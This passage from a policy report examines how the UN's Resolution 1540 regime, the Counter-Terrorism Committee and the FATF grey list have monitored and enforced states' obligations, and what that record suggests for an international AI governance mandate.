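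Costa Rica is an example of a successful arrangement. Its government wanted to write a national action plan, a voluntary document setting out how it will close its gaps. A committee of the Organization of American States led a first workshop in August 2025. UNODA organised a second in San José on 29 and 30 April 2026, with the 1540 Committee and the same regional body, and Germany paid for it. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions took part. The government was still developing the plan after both workshops.

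### Committees without chairs, 2025 and 2026

Each Council committee needs a chair to call meetings, follow up on unfinished business and speak for the committee. The chair is usually an elected Council member. Council members negotiate the chairs of all the committees as a package, and the Council announces the result in a presidential note, which all fifteen members must agree to. A dispute over one committee can therefore leave every other committee without a chair.

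In 2025 the members took five months to agree on who would chair the Council's subsidiary bodies. Several of the five newly elected countries wanted to chair the same ones, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's working methods. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025) listed the chairs on 29 May, and the 1540 Committee's work for the year began in earnest only then. Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, chaired the Committee.

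The Committee then made up some of the lost time. In October it held an open briefing at which 42 states and nine international organisations spoke. In December it ran a course in Panama City for national points of contact, the officials who deal with the Committee on their country's behalf. This was the first such course for Latin America and the Caribbean since 2016. The Committee also published its first technical reference guide, on export controls. The guide is voluntary and covers only part of the resolution. In 2011 the Council had asked the Committee to consider preparing such a guide, so states waited more than fourteen years for it. A committee on AI would need to issue guidance much faster, or the models covered by the guidance would be long out of use when it was published.

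The chairs' terms ended on 31 December 2025, and the members again failed to agree on successors. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces the first disagreement to American opposition to Colombia as chair of the Haiti sanctions committee. Colombia gave up that post in December, but a more serious dispute over Iran followed. Western members hold that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025 and that the committee overseeing them exists again. China and Russia say the sanctions have expired and refuse any package that includes an Iran committee.

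A dispute over sanctions on Iran left the 1540 Committee without a chair. Under a 2023 rule, the Council's president takes over the duties of missing chairs in January, and members informally extended this to later months. But the presidency changes every month, and between February and June it passed from the United Kingdom to the United States, Bahrain, China and Colombia. These countries dealt only with selected urgent tasks, partly because they were busy with other work. Some members apparently also feared that if the committees worked normally, nobody would hurry to compromise.

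The United States, as Council president for March, therefore gave the Committee's annual briefing on 16 March 2026. Only six of the nine experts were then in post, and the Committee was still considering candidates for the other three places. The Secretary-General had appointed a new coordinator for the Group, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, in January. Many Council members asked for chairs to be appointed on time and for the vacancies to be filled.

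To get around the Iran dispute, Colombia proposed that the members agree orally on a chair for the Iran committee, that the committee meet to appoint that person, and that the Council then publish a list of all the other chairs. Most members accepted this, including the three Western permanent members, who had previously refused to separate the Iran post from the rest. China and Russia were uncomfortable with it because the Iran committee would have to meet.

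On 19 August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 said in a joint statement that the Council's subsidiary bodies still had no chairs after eight months, the longest delay in its history (Latvia's Foreign Ministry, *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies*, 2026). The argument about Iran continued on 17 September, when Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the work of a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Eleven members voted for the draft.

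The 1540 Committee kept working without a chair. The United Kingdom, its usual vice-chair, submitted a work programme running to January 2027, and the Committee adopted it without objection. The Committee also continued preparing for the 2027 comprehensive review. In December 2025, while it still had a chair, it had published a paper on how to conduct the review. The experts then began updating the matrices, and the Committee invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026. A small staff can do much of this desk work without a chair. Persuading a reluctant government to reply, or settling a disagreement between members, is harder with a different president every month.

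One reform that Security Council Report discusses would let chairs keep their posts while their countries remain on the Council. Panama's term lasts until the end of 2026, so under this rule Alfaro de Alba could have stayed on and the 1540 Committee would have had a chair all year. Another reform would have a vice-chair take over automatically, which would have put the United Kingdom in charge. Neither reform would require amending the UN Charter, but Council members would still have to agree to it.

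If the Council set up an AI committee in the same way, the appointment of its chair would be part of the same package. The United States and China could agree about AI and still leave the committee without a chair because they disagreed about Iran.

### The case for a cooperative system

The 1540 Committee waits for invitations and publishes only what states allow, so it may look too weak to be worth copying. Its defenders answer that a stricter body would have lost states' cooperation. Many governments in 2004 resented having fifteen countries write laws for them. The Council could not send inspectors everywhere, so it needed these governments' officials to explain their own laws, which they could easily have declined to do.

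In 2004, India objected to the Council's taking on wider powers to legislate and asked who would monitor the monitors. In February 2026, the Indian government and UNODA ran their second annual course on Resolution 1540 and export controls at India's customs academy in Palasamudram. More than 20 officials from nine Asian and African countries attended. India had its own reasons to take export controls seriously, so the Committee's mild manner is not the only reason it cooperated. But India would probably have been less willing if the Committee had begun by grading its laws.

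Participation is wide. By March 2026, 185 states had sent at least a first report and 157 had named a point of contact. The Stimson Center points out that reporting can also help states domestically, because it makes their ministries of trade, health, finance and foreign affairs compare what they are doing.

Some of this participation is minimal, however. In 2020 the Stimson Center surveyed the points of contact of 105 states and received 34 replies. Many respondents had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role. The Committee counts a state as taking part even if it names an official, sends a report and then does very little.

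The cooperative approach works best where a government is willing to act but lacks lawyers, equipment or money, as is true of many states that ask the 1540 Committee for help. Most frontier AI developers work in the United States and China, which have plenty of lawyers and engineers. If either government chose not to regulate its AI companies, an offer of training would be unlikely to change that decision.

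## What states have done under the resolution since 2004

The 185 states that have sent the 1540 Committee at least one report do not necessarily comply with Resolution 1540. A state can report without having passed a new law, or pass a law and not enforce it. Even a law that is routinely enforced may never have stopped a weapon, perhaps because nobody in that country was trying to build one. The Committee has counted reports carefully and laws fairly well, but its published figures contain little about enforcement and almost nothing about weapons prevented.

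### Who has reported

The Security Council asked states for first reports by 28 October 2004. About 50 states met the deadline and some 120 had reported by June 2005, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The remaining reports came in slowly. The 2011 and 2016 figures below come from the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) and *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016), and the 2024 figures come from UNODA.

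| | April 2011 | April 2016 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had sent a first report | 168 | 176 | 185 |
| States that had sent further information | 105 | 113 | 124 |
| Reports received in total | 350 | 430 | 538 |
| States with a voluntary action plan | 3 | 23 | 39 |

Governments sent 331 of these reports between 2004 and 2008, but only 19 in the next 28 months. From April 2016 to the end of 2024 they sent 108, or about twelve a year. For 2024, UNODA names only Saudi Arabia as having added to an earlier report.

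Sixty-one states have sent nothing since their first report. At least half of those reports date from 2008 or earlier, because only 30 states have reported for the first time since then. A state that described its laws in 2005 and has sent nothing since counts towards the 185 in the same way as one that reports every two years.

Of the 17 states that had not reported by April 2016, 13 were in Africa, three in the Asia-Pacific region and one in Latin America and the Caribbean. Eight had still not reported when the 1540 Committee (2025) wrote to them again in September 2025. None of the eight had done so by March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026).

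An action plan is better evidence of a government's intentions than a report, because the government has to name its own gaps. In 2011 only Argentina, Canada and the United States had sent one. By the end of 2024 the Committee had received 48 plans from 39 states, including some updated versions. The Stimson Center puts the number of states at 47, but it probably counted plans. Either way, about four in five governments have never submitted a plan.

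More states have named a point of contact, 123 of them by 2020. When the Stimson Center surveyed these officials that year, only about a third replied, and many of those expressed confusion about their role. The confusion may be worse among the officials who did not reply, since they were probably less engaged.

### Which laws are on the books

The Committee has carried out three comprehensive reviews. The first, in 2009, centred on a three-day meeting attended by 41 states and 21 organisations and other bodies, as the Committee later told the Council. The review recommended that the Committee collect information better and give priority help to states that had not reported. The 2016 review includes a detailed count of laws that the experts drew from the matrices of all 193 states. After the 2022 review, the Council repeated that many states still needed assistance.

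Each state could have up to 332 measures under paragraphs 2 and 3. For example, a law against making biological weapons is one measure and the penalty for breaking it is another. By April 2016, the experts had recorded 30,632 of the 64,076 possible measures worldwide, or 48 per cent. The average state had 93 measures in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. The table gives the share of possible measures recorded by April 2016, with the change since 2011 in percentage points.

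| Duty | All weapons | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions (paragraph 2) | 66% (+15) | 61% (+17) | 74% (+15) | 62% (+13) |
| Accounting, security and physical protection (3(a) and 3(b)) | 42% (+5) | 53% (+9) | 40% (+3) | 27% (−1) |
| Border and export controls (3(c) and 3(d)) | 43% (+5) | 44% (+7) | 44% (+5) | 40% (+3) |

States have done the most on prohibitions, which a parliament can enact in a single statute and which cost little until someone is prosecuted. Controls on materials require yearly spending on inspectors, locks and licensing officers. Biological security is the weakest area. Only 52 states had laws requiring laboratories and factories to account for dangerous biological materials when producing or using them, and only 50 required physical protection. A group that used an AI model to help plan a biological attack would still need a pathogen,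 but in most countries no law recorded in the matrices would require a laboratory to check whether one was missing.

The prohibitions have gaps too. In 2016, 152 states had a law against private use of biological weapons, but only 118 had one against developing them. For nuclear weapons, 151 states prohibited use and 82 prohibited development. In a state without a ban on development, prosecutors might be unable to charge a group that had designed a weapon with an AI model until it tried to buy materials or equipment.

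Regional differences are wide. Western European and similar states had 85 per cent of the possible measures and Eastern European states 80 per cent, against 41 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, 39 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean and 28 per cent in Africa. Latin America and the Caribbean had 74 per cent of the prohibitions but only 26 per cent of the border and export controls. Africa had 48 per cent of the prohibitions and 18 per cent of the controls, while the Western group had 89 and 90 per cent.

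A government would most likely use export laws to control the weights of AI models. In 2016, 137 states had export control legislation for nuclear-related items, 130 for chemical items and 103 for biological items. But only about 70 included technology, as opposed to materials, on their control lists for any of the three weapon types. Sixty had some form of catch-all clause for unlisted items. So even if the Council had declared model weights to be controlled technology that year, well over half of the world's governments would have had no technology list to add them to.

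These totals change when states change their laws, but also when the experts read existing laws differently. The number of states with laws on accounting for biological materials in production and use fell from at least 62 in 2011 to 52 in 2016. The 1540 Committee attributes the drop in biological measures to a stricter reading of existing ones. Some measures counted as new came from laws that states had passed before 2010 and the experts had missed. The Committee also put the average for 2011 at 128 in its report of that year and at 134 five years later. Some of the increase to 159 must reflect new legislation, since the experts also recorded laws that states had adopted after 2010, but the totals do not separate these laws from changes in how the experts counted.

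A low score can also be harmless, because a country with no reactor has little need for rules on guarding one. One UN regional group had about 500 civilian nuclear facilities and another had four, and the groups that used less nuclear energy had fewer measures for nuclear materials. The Committee acknowledged that the count does not adjust for such differences. Weak trade controls can do harm even in a country with no chemical industry, because smugglers can still move cargo through its ports, as Khan did through Dubai.

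### What one national report contains

The Government of Kazakhstan sent a seven-page update, *Report of Kazakhstan on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2019), nine months after a letter from the Committee's chair. Kazakhstan has good reason to take the subject seriously because it produces uranium and guards the former Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk.

Much of the information is specific. An export control law of 2007 covers exports, imports, transit and end users, and includes a catch-all clause. Officials compiled the control list from the lists of four supplier groups and last updated it in May 2018. The customs service set up an export control office in 2017 and sent staff to 37 road checkpoints in 2018. It also added risk profiles for nuclear, chemical and biological goods to its electronic declaration system. Of 58 checkpoints on the Russian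 and Kyrgyz borders, 33 had fixed radiation detectors, and the border guards had twelve more detection systems mounted on vans.

An expert filling in the matrix could mark an X for most of this. But the government gives no figures for licences granted or refused, companies inspected, cargoes seized or people prosecuted. For criminal offences it cites the whole Criminal Code of 2014 without naming an article or a penalty, so a reader cannot tell whether developing a biological weapon is a crime in Kazakhstan. The part on biology mostly describes what state institutes do. Radiation detectors would not find a nerve-agent ingredient or a file of technical drawings.

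Some of the material is padding. The government lists its ratification of the Arms Trade Treaty, which deals with conventional weapons. It also lists the Nuclear Suppliers Group among the agreements it has "ratified", though the group is an informal arrangement with no treaty to ratify.

The government's one claim about results is that nobody stole equipment or components from its nuclear facilities while its troops were guarding them. That would be valuable to know, but the claim comes from the authority responsible for the guarding, and the Committee has no inspectors who could check it.

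The government is more candid about the gaps in its system. In 2019, fifteen years after the resolution, it was still drafting stronger controls on brokers and technical assistance. Parliament was also considering a bill to let officials list people involved in financing weapons proliferation and freeze their transactions.

A government could write a very similar report under an AI mandate. It could cite a licensing statute, a safety institute and a training course without saying whether any company had failed a test or been refused a licence.

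### From a statute to a prosecution

The Committee's enforcement column mostly records whether the law provides a penalty or gives some authority the power to act, and does not count cases. Even so, fewer states have entries there than in the column for laws. In 2016, 179 states had a legal duty to account for nuclear material in production and use, but only 108 had a measure to enforce it. For the ban on making nuclear weapons the numbers were 146 and 117, and for the ban on making biological weapons 129 and 105, so dozens of states had banned an activity without setting out what would happen to people who broke the ban.

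According to UNODA, officials who run these systems repeatedly said at a forum in Manila in March 2026 that lists and licensing procedures alone no longer show whether export controls are effective. They also wanted to look at how early a government spots risks and how thoroughly institutions follow their own compliance rules.

Prosecutions would be an ambiguous measure of enforcement, because a country with none may have deterred all violations or may not be looking for them. Refused licences, audits and intercepted shipments would be more informative, because they happen often enough to compare from year to year. Governments have some reason not to disclose them, since smugglers could use a list of intercepted shipments to learn which routes to avoid.

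Such figures should be easier to collect for frontier AI. A regulator that supervises a few large developers could publish how many models it examined, how many failed and what the companies then changed. Counting the people who download and alter open-weight models would be much harder.

### Whether the resolution caused the laws

Many of the laws in the matrices would exist without Resolution 1540. Most of the 179 states with nuclear accounting rules have them because of safeguards agreements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The number of states with controls on financing illicit trade in nuclear-related goods rose from 33 to 109 between 2011 and 2016. But the 1540 Committee attributes these controls mainly to laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, where governments follow the recommendations of a separate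 body, the Financial Action Task Force.

One way to look for the resolution's own effect is to examine duties that it imposes but no treaty does. No binding treaty on nuclear proliferation or terrorism covers the missiles and other systems that deliver nuclear weapons. In 2011, 40 states prohibited non-State actors from having these systems, and in 2016, 41 did. Over the same period, the number of states that banned private use of nuclear weapons, which terrorism treaties do address, rose from 105 to 151. This suggests that parliaments mainly pass laws that a treaty already requires, and that the Council's order alone leads very few to legislate.

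Chemical weapons provide a counterexample. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require states to prohibit transport, but the resolution does, and the number of states with such a ban rose from 50 to 106. Some of the increase may again reflect how the experts read the laws, but it is still large, and the treaty cannot explain it.

A law written for another purpose may not cover everything Resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit. Counter-terrorism statutes, for example, usually require prosecutors to prove a terrorist motive, which the resolution does not. A state that relies on its terrorism law may therefore be unable to convict a dealer like Khan who sells for money.

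Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) describes a comparison by the Group of Experts of states' laws with their participation in events about the resolution. States that took part tended to have implemented more of the resolution. The Committee similarly observes that recorded measures in Africa rose by ten percentage points after 2011, while it was working closely with the African Union. Both findings are consistent with workshops helping, but governments that already plan to legislate are also more likely to attend, and states that start with few measures have more room to improve. States with the lowest scores in 2011 gained about twelve points on average by 2016, compared with four for those with the highest. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar states that did and did not receive help, starting before the help arrived.

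Individual countries provide more direct evidence. In its 2019 report, Kazakhstan's government describes the financing bill as a measure to implement Resolution 1540. The declaration of policy in the Philippines' 2015 Strategic Trade Management Act also names the resolution. However, governments may cite an international duty to justify a law they want anyway.

Malaysia's case is more ambiguous. A factory there had machined parts for Khan's network, and the government has linked its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to the resolution. But the act came six years later, and the lower house passed it shortly before the prime minister travelled to a nuclear security summit in Washington. American pressure and the wish to keep attracting high-technology trade probably mattered at least as much as the resolution. Singapore adopted its Strategic Goods (Control) Act in 2002, before the resolution.

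All three Southeast Asian countries belong to the regional association ASEAN. By March 2026, almost 22 years after the Council made export controls compulsory, five of ASEAN's eleven members still had no national export control legislation. All eleven had the same legal duty, so trade, outside pressure and domestic politics must account for much of the difference. The resolution's most likely contribution was to give officials who already wanted a law an argument to use with their ministers, and to give foreign donors a reason to help them.

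### ISIL and the difficulty of counting prevented weapons

These laws are all meant to prevent attacks, but at least one group has made and used chemical weapons since 2004. In 2016 a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Islamic State group (ISIL) had used sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Council members then argued about whether the 1540 Committee's review should refer to that investigation, which had also blamed the Syrian government for other attacks. According to Security Council Report, this was one of the last disputes delaying the text.

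Resolution 1540 depends on governments that control their territory, and ISIL had driven the Iraqi and Syrian governments out of large areas, so ISIL's chemical weapons cannot simply be counted as a failure of the resolution. From June 2014 ISIL held Mosul, a city with a university, laboratories and industry, and Iraq could not enforce its criminal law against the people making mustard agent there. Export controls in neighbouring countries could have made some ingredients harder to get, but ISIL also used chlorine, which water-treatment plants need and which no government could keep out of a large city.

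The case does show a limit of any system that relies on states to police private actors. States do this through police and courts, and a group that takes over territory removes them. This is less of a worry for training frontier AI models, which needs large data centres with steady power and specialised chips, than for open-weight models, which a group could run on captured equipment.

A defender of the resolution can reply that ISIL's weapons were crude, that other groups have not managed even that, and that there might have been many more attacks without it. This could well be true, but such attacks are so rare that the record can hardly confirm it. Suppose, for illustration, that without the resolution private groups would carry out one major chemical or biological attack every ten years on average, at random times, and that the resolution halves this rate. Over 22 years one would expect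 2.2 attacks without the resolution and 1.1 with it. The chance of seeing one attack or none would be about 70 per cent if the resolution had halved the rate and about 35 per cent if it had no effect, so a record that quiet would be only weak evidence that the resolution had worked.

Observing for a century would help, because under the same assumptions there would be only about a 7 per cent chance of five or fewer attacks if the resolution had no effect. But other things would also change over a century, including technology, the number of people with a biology degree and the aims of terrorist groups.

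Evaluators therefore have to study earlier steps, such as whether a laboratory locks its freezer or a customs officer opens the right container. They can then judge whether the system is working as designed, but they still have to assume that the design prevents attacks. An AI mandate aimed at rare catastrophes would have the same problem. Neither the absence of a disaster nor a single disaster would prove whether the mandate had made a difference. Evaluators would have far more to count if companies had to report less serious incidents, such as a theft of model weights or a customer caught seeking help with a pathogen.

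### Why many states have done little

The usual explanation is lack of capacity, which Security Council Report (2010) said was delaying many states' laws as well as their responses to the UN. The regional figures fit this explanation, since Africa had both the lowest score and most of the missing reports. The Stimson Center adds that governments with few officials find it hard to set priorities among the overlapping demands of treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups.

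Few governments have asked for help, though, which suggests that lack of capacity is not the whole problem. Between the first two comprehensive reviews, the 1540 Committee received 14 requests and 45 offers. It reported that in 2022 no state sent a new request that needed matching with a donor. In the year to October 2025 it received five such requests, while 46 states and 20 international organisations were offering assistance. A ministry that is too small to draft a law may also be too small to draft a good request. It may also have noticed that requests often bring no help. By 2016, very few had been answered by an offer that resulted in assistance.

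Direct help with the paperwork does seem to have done some good. In 2010, 28 states had never reported. The Committee's chair invited them all to a meeting, and twelve came. With the Committee's approval, the experts prepared a draft matrix for each non-reporting state, so that its officials could correct a draft instead of starting from a blank form. Four years after Resolution 1540, 155 states had reported, and 30 more have done so since.

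Many governments have more urgent needs, such as hospitals, than a licensing office for goods their country does not make. The link between nuclear energy use and nuclear security laws suggests that states legislate where they see a danger at home. Those priorities make sense domestically, but they leave gaps for smugglers, who need only one badly guarded route. Governments without an AI industry would have the same reason to put off an AI law.

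Reporting fatigue explains the falling number of reports rather well, but it does not explain missing laws. Governments sent more than three quarters of all the reports received by April 2016 in the first few years, when the request was new, and many never reported again. Between 2011 and 2016 states sent only 80 reports, yet the average number of measures rose by 25. The experts had to find more and more of the information themselves, in official documents that governments had published or given to other organisations. A state that stops reporting may still be legislating, so the Committee should not treat a lack of reports as a sign of neglect.

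Doubts about the Council's right to give such orders explain little of the present gap in laws. They were strong in 2004, but much of the early criticism had faded by 2010, which Security Council Report credits partly to the Committee's efforts to work with governments and find donors for them. In 2013 the African Union's assembly called for further promotion and implementation of the resolution in Africa, the region with the lowest score. India and Pakistan, two of the sharpest early critics, both sent the Committee additional information between 2008 and 2011, and Pakistan did so twice. Distrust of monitoring has lasted longer. In 2016 some participants in the review still feared that any discussion of gaps would turn into "naming and shaming".

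## What happens when a state does not comply

A government that ignores Resolution 1540 breaks international law, but it faces no penalty unless the Security Council makes a further decision. The Council would have to treat the state's inaction as a threat to the peace and choose a measure such as a trade restriction. Any permanent member could veto that decision to protect itself or another country.

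The Council appears never to have penalised a state for failing to carry out the resolution. It sanctioned North Korea and Iran in 2006 for their governments' own nuclear programmes, not for failing to police private dealers. States that never reported have received letters, an invitation to a meeting and offers of help. Most of the states with the fewest laws are poor and have no weapons industry, so it would be hard to call a missing statute there a threat to world peace. Cutting off their trade would probably do more harm than the gap in their laws.

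Individual governments can apply pressure, for instance by refusing export licences for buyers in a country with weak controls. American pressure probably helped produce Malaysia's 2010 export law. But such pressure depends on what the stronger government wants at the time.

### Lessons for cyberspace

The Stimson Center regards the lack of penalties as part of a collaborative approach. Its case study draws lessons from Resolution 1540 for cyberspace, where UN members have agreed on norms for state behavior, such as not damaging one another's critical infrastructure. They have not fully agreed on what a state must do to show that it follows these norms. Cyber norms have no equivalent of the 1540 matrix, which gave governments a clearer idea of what the Council expected.

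The Stimson Center recommends persuading each government that better cybersecurity is worth paying for, with attention to how one country's weak defences can harm others. It would link assistance to economic development, fund reporting, and make someone clearly responsible for coordinating the many existing programmes. It also favours UNODA's use of regional coordinators, because a single Council member cannot easily obstruct work outside the 1540 Committee.

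Like the 1540 Committee's own methods, this advice suits governments that lack money or expertise, but not a government that deliberately hacks its neighbours. Resolution 1540 also legally requires states to control private actors, while the cyber norms are voluntary and mostly concern states' own conduct. The Stimson Center acknowledges that states need to discuss the consequences of ignoring the norms, but it does not propose any. It mentions AI as another technology whose risks many states may not appreciate.

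### Visits under Resolution 1373

Resolution 1373, the Council's 2001 order on terrorism, also works through domestic law. It requires states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists refuge and freeze their assets. The Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, monitors compliance. In 2004 the Council gave it a permanent expert body, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), which has several dozen staff, compared with at most nine experts for Resolution 1540.

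CTED first assesses a state's laws and institutions from documents. With the government's consent, a team then visits for several days, often with specialists from bodies such as Interpol, and questions prosecutors, police, border officials and bank supervisors. It writes a report with recommendations, which the committee sends to the government, and later asks what the government has done about them. CTED can also put the government in touch with donors. A visit lets experts learn whether officials use a law, which the 1540 matrix does not record.

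The review process under Resolution 1373 ends with recommendations. There is no public ranking of states and no automatic penalty, and a government can refuse a visit from the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). Nearly every UN member still reported within about two years of the resolution, much faster than under Resolution 1540, probably because the attacks of 11 September were so recent. It is hard to tell how many of the laws that followed were due to CTED, since many governments were responding to attacks at home or to international financial standards.

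The Council has also added to states' duties over time. Resolution 2396 of 2017 required all states to develop systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints, to identify terrorists. According to Just Security's *Global Governance of Emerging Technologies*, no universal, binding rules governed how states could use those systems. The Counter-Terrorism Committee followed up with non-binding principles on privacy and oversight, and later issued others on drones and new payment methods. A government that wanted to watch its critics was therefore legally required to acquire the equipment but could ignore the detailed advice on restraint. Just Security defends non-binding guidance as a quick way to provide some safeguards in an emergency, but a UN human rights expert has complained that the processes behind it are often not transparent.

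### How the FATF puts pressure on states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. It has about 40 members, and most other countries take part through regional bodies. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, and it cannot impose fines.

The process starts with a peer review, in which assessors from other countries read a state's laws and visit its institutions. They grade its compliance with each recommendation and, under eleven headings, how well its system works in practice. According to the FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, 20 or more poor grades on the recommendations, or low grades under six of the eleven headings, triggered a further review. The government then had a year to improve. If it did too little, the FATF agreed an action plan with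 it and could name it publicly.

Countries working through an action plan go on what is commonly called the grey list. The FATF does not ask anyone to restrict business with them or even to make extra checks. The black list is for countries with more serious failings. In October 2026 it contained three countries, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on transactions with Myanmar.

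The grey list matters because of banks. Regulators can heavily fine a bank that handles a criminal's money, so banks may charge more for payments from a listed country or stop handling them. Companies there then find it harder to borrow abroad or get paid. According to a UCLA summary, the political scientist Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that local banks respond by lobbying their government for the laws the FATF wants.

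### Whether listing changes laws

By October 2024 the FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and jurisdictions, and 85 of them (76 per cent) had made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to FATF text reproduced in *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. However, the FATF itself decides when reforms are sufficient, and some of these countries would have changed their laws anyway. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes policy change to pressure from banks and investors, at least where a country competes for their money.

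*The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, gives examples that support the idea that governments respond to grey listing or the threat of it. South Africa passed a law on financial crime in December 2022, while it was trying to avoid the grey list, but the FATF listed it two months later. Mauritius joined the list in 2020, set up a compulsory register of companies' real owners and was off the list by the end of 2021.

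Resolution 1540 allows a rough comparison between a duty backed by financial pressure and one without it. In 2012 the FATF adopted guidance on proliferation financing. Between 2011 and 2016, controls on financing illicit nuclear trade, which the FATF's standards also encouraged, spread quickly, while bans on private possession of nuclear delivery systems, which only the Council required, hardly spread at all. The difference remains even after allowing for changes in how the experts read the laws.

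Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Kida and Paetzold (2021) used machine learning to estimate the effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. U4 reports their result as an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for a country that produces $25 billion a quarter. When they tested for a sudden change around the date of listing, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list.

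Some earlier studies found little or no effect from listing. U4 cites one from 2022 that found no evidence that capital flows shrank in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after they were listed. Listed countries have weak financial supervision, which may have already put investors off, and banks may react during the review, before the announcement. Banks can also buy detailed information about individual customers, so they may learn little from a list of countries. Even if listing doesn't drive investors away, the FATF could still influence governments, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave has a reason to act. But the threat might weaken if enough ministers concluded that it was exaggerated.

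There is fairly good evidence that listing prompts new laws, but the evidence that it costs money is mixed. Neither shows that listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not address this.

### Objections to the lists

One objection is that governments pass laws only to get off the list. Uganda adopted laws and regulations on money laundering and terrorism between 2015 and 2017, and the FATF removed it from the list in November 2017. In February 2020 it was back on the list, with poor grades on 21 of the 40 recommendations. The FATF had meanwhile begun to grade results as well as laws, so Uganda's system may not have become worse. Still, Uganda evidently did not need a system that worked well to get off the list the first time. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research from 2025 arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

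The costs also fall mainly on poorer countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and they cite other work that links listing to lower development aid. A country such as Senegal may lack the money to train its bank staff, and listing does not help it raise that money. The FATF has partly accepted this criticism. In October 2024, it announced that it would give priority to its own members, to high-income countries and to countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF, 2024). The least developed countries will go through the process only if they pose a significant risk, and may then get two years to improve instead of one. The FATF expects this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

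Charities have suffered too. The FATF used to describe non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Some governments used its standards to justify restricting groups that criticised them, and banks closed the accounts of aid organisations in war zones because checking the payments cost more than the accounts earned. The FATF dropped the description in 2016 and revised the standard again in 2023 to discourage blanket restrictions. University laboratories and small open-source projects could be in a similar position under an AI mandate, since a government that needed to show it was acting might find them easier to restrict than a large company.

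A small group of mostly rich countries wrote the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rules that nearly every country now has to follow. None of the 65 jurisdictions that the FATF listed between 2010 and 2020 belonged to the G7. The FATF does list some wealthy places, such as Monaco, which left the grey list in October 2026. But it has not yet shown that it would list a country whose banks other countries cannot do without.

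### Adding penalties to an AI mandate

The Council could try to write penalties into an AI mandate from the start. It did something similar in Resolution 2231 of 2015, which lifted UN sanctions on Iran. Any participant in the Iran nuclear deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued sanctions relief but could not veto the return of sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025, starting the dispute that later delayed the appointment of committee chairs.

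An AI mandate could likewise stop sales of advanced chips to a state unless the Council voted to continue them. But the permanent members would have to agree to this in advance. The United States and China would hardly accept a procedure that either could use against the other, and if they exempted themselves, the procedure would not apply to the countries with most of the leading developers.

The Council could also set the duty and leave the consequences to a separate body, as it has partly done with proliferation financing. Since 2008 its resolutions have encouraged states to take account of the FATF's guidance. An equivalent body for AI could review states and publish a list of those with weak oversight, but it would need somebody to act on the list. Banks had a strong reason to act on the FATF's list because their regulators could punish them. Cloud companies and chip sellers might not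 have such a reason unless their own governments made them liable for supplying a listed country. Several large cloud companies may also be reluctant to act because they develop AI models or invest in developers.

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that does not need the Security Council. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and certify states, not companies, for meeting them. Its assessors would check whether a state had put the standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would supervise the companies, so foreign inspectors would be less likely to learn trade secrets. A state without its own experts could ask the organization to inspect companies on its behalf.

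Certified states would then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling chips to those states. A state would eventually have to adopt these trade rules to be certified. Governments usually hesitate to punish one another because each would prefer that another government bear the cost. Under this system, every member's law would already require the punishment, so a government would have to act to avoid imposing it. The proposal covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military controls to take longer.

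Trager and colleagues' main model is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines. If American officials find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement, so the figures are weak evidence that the audits work. A stronger argument for the model is that states have accepted this kind of trade condition for decades.

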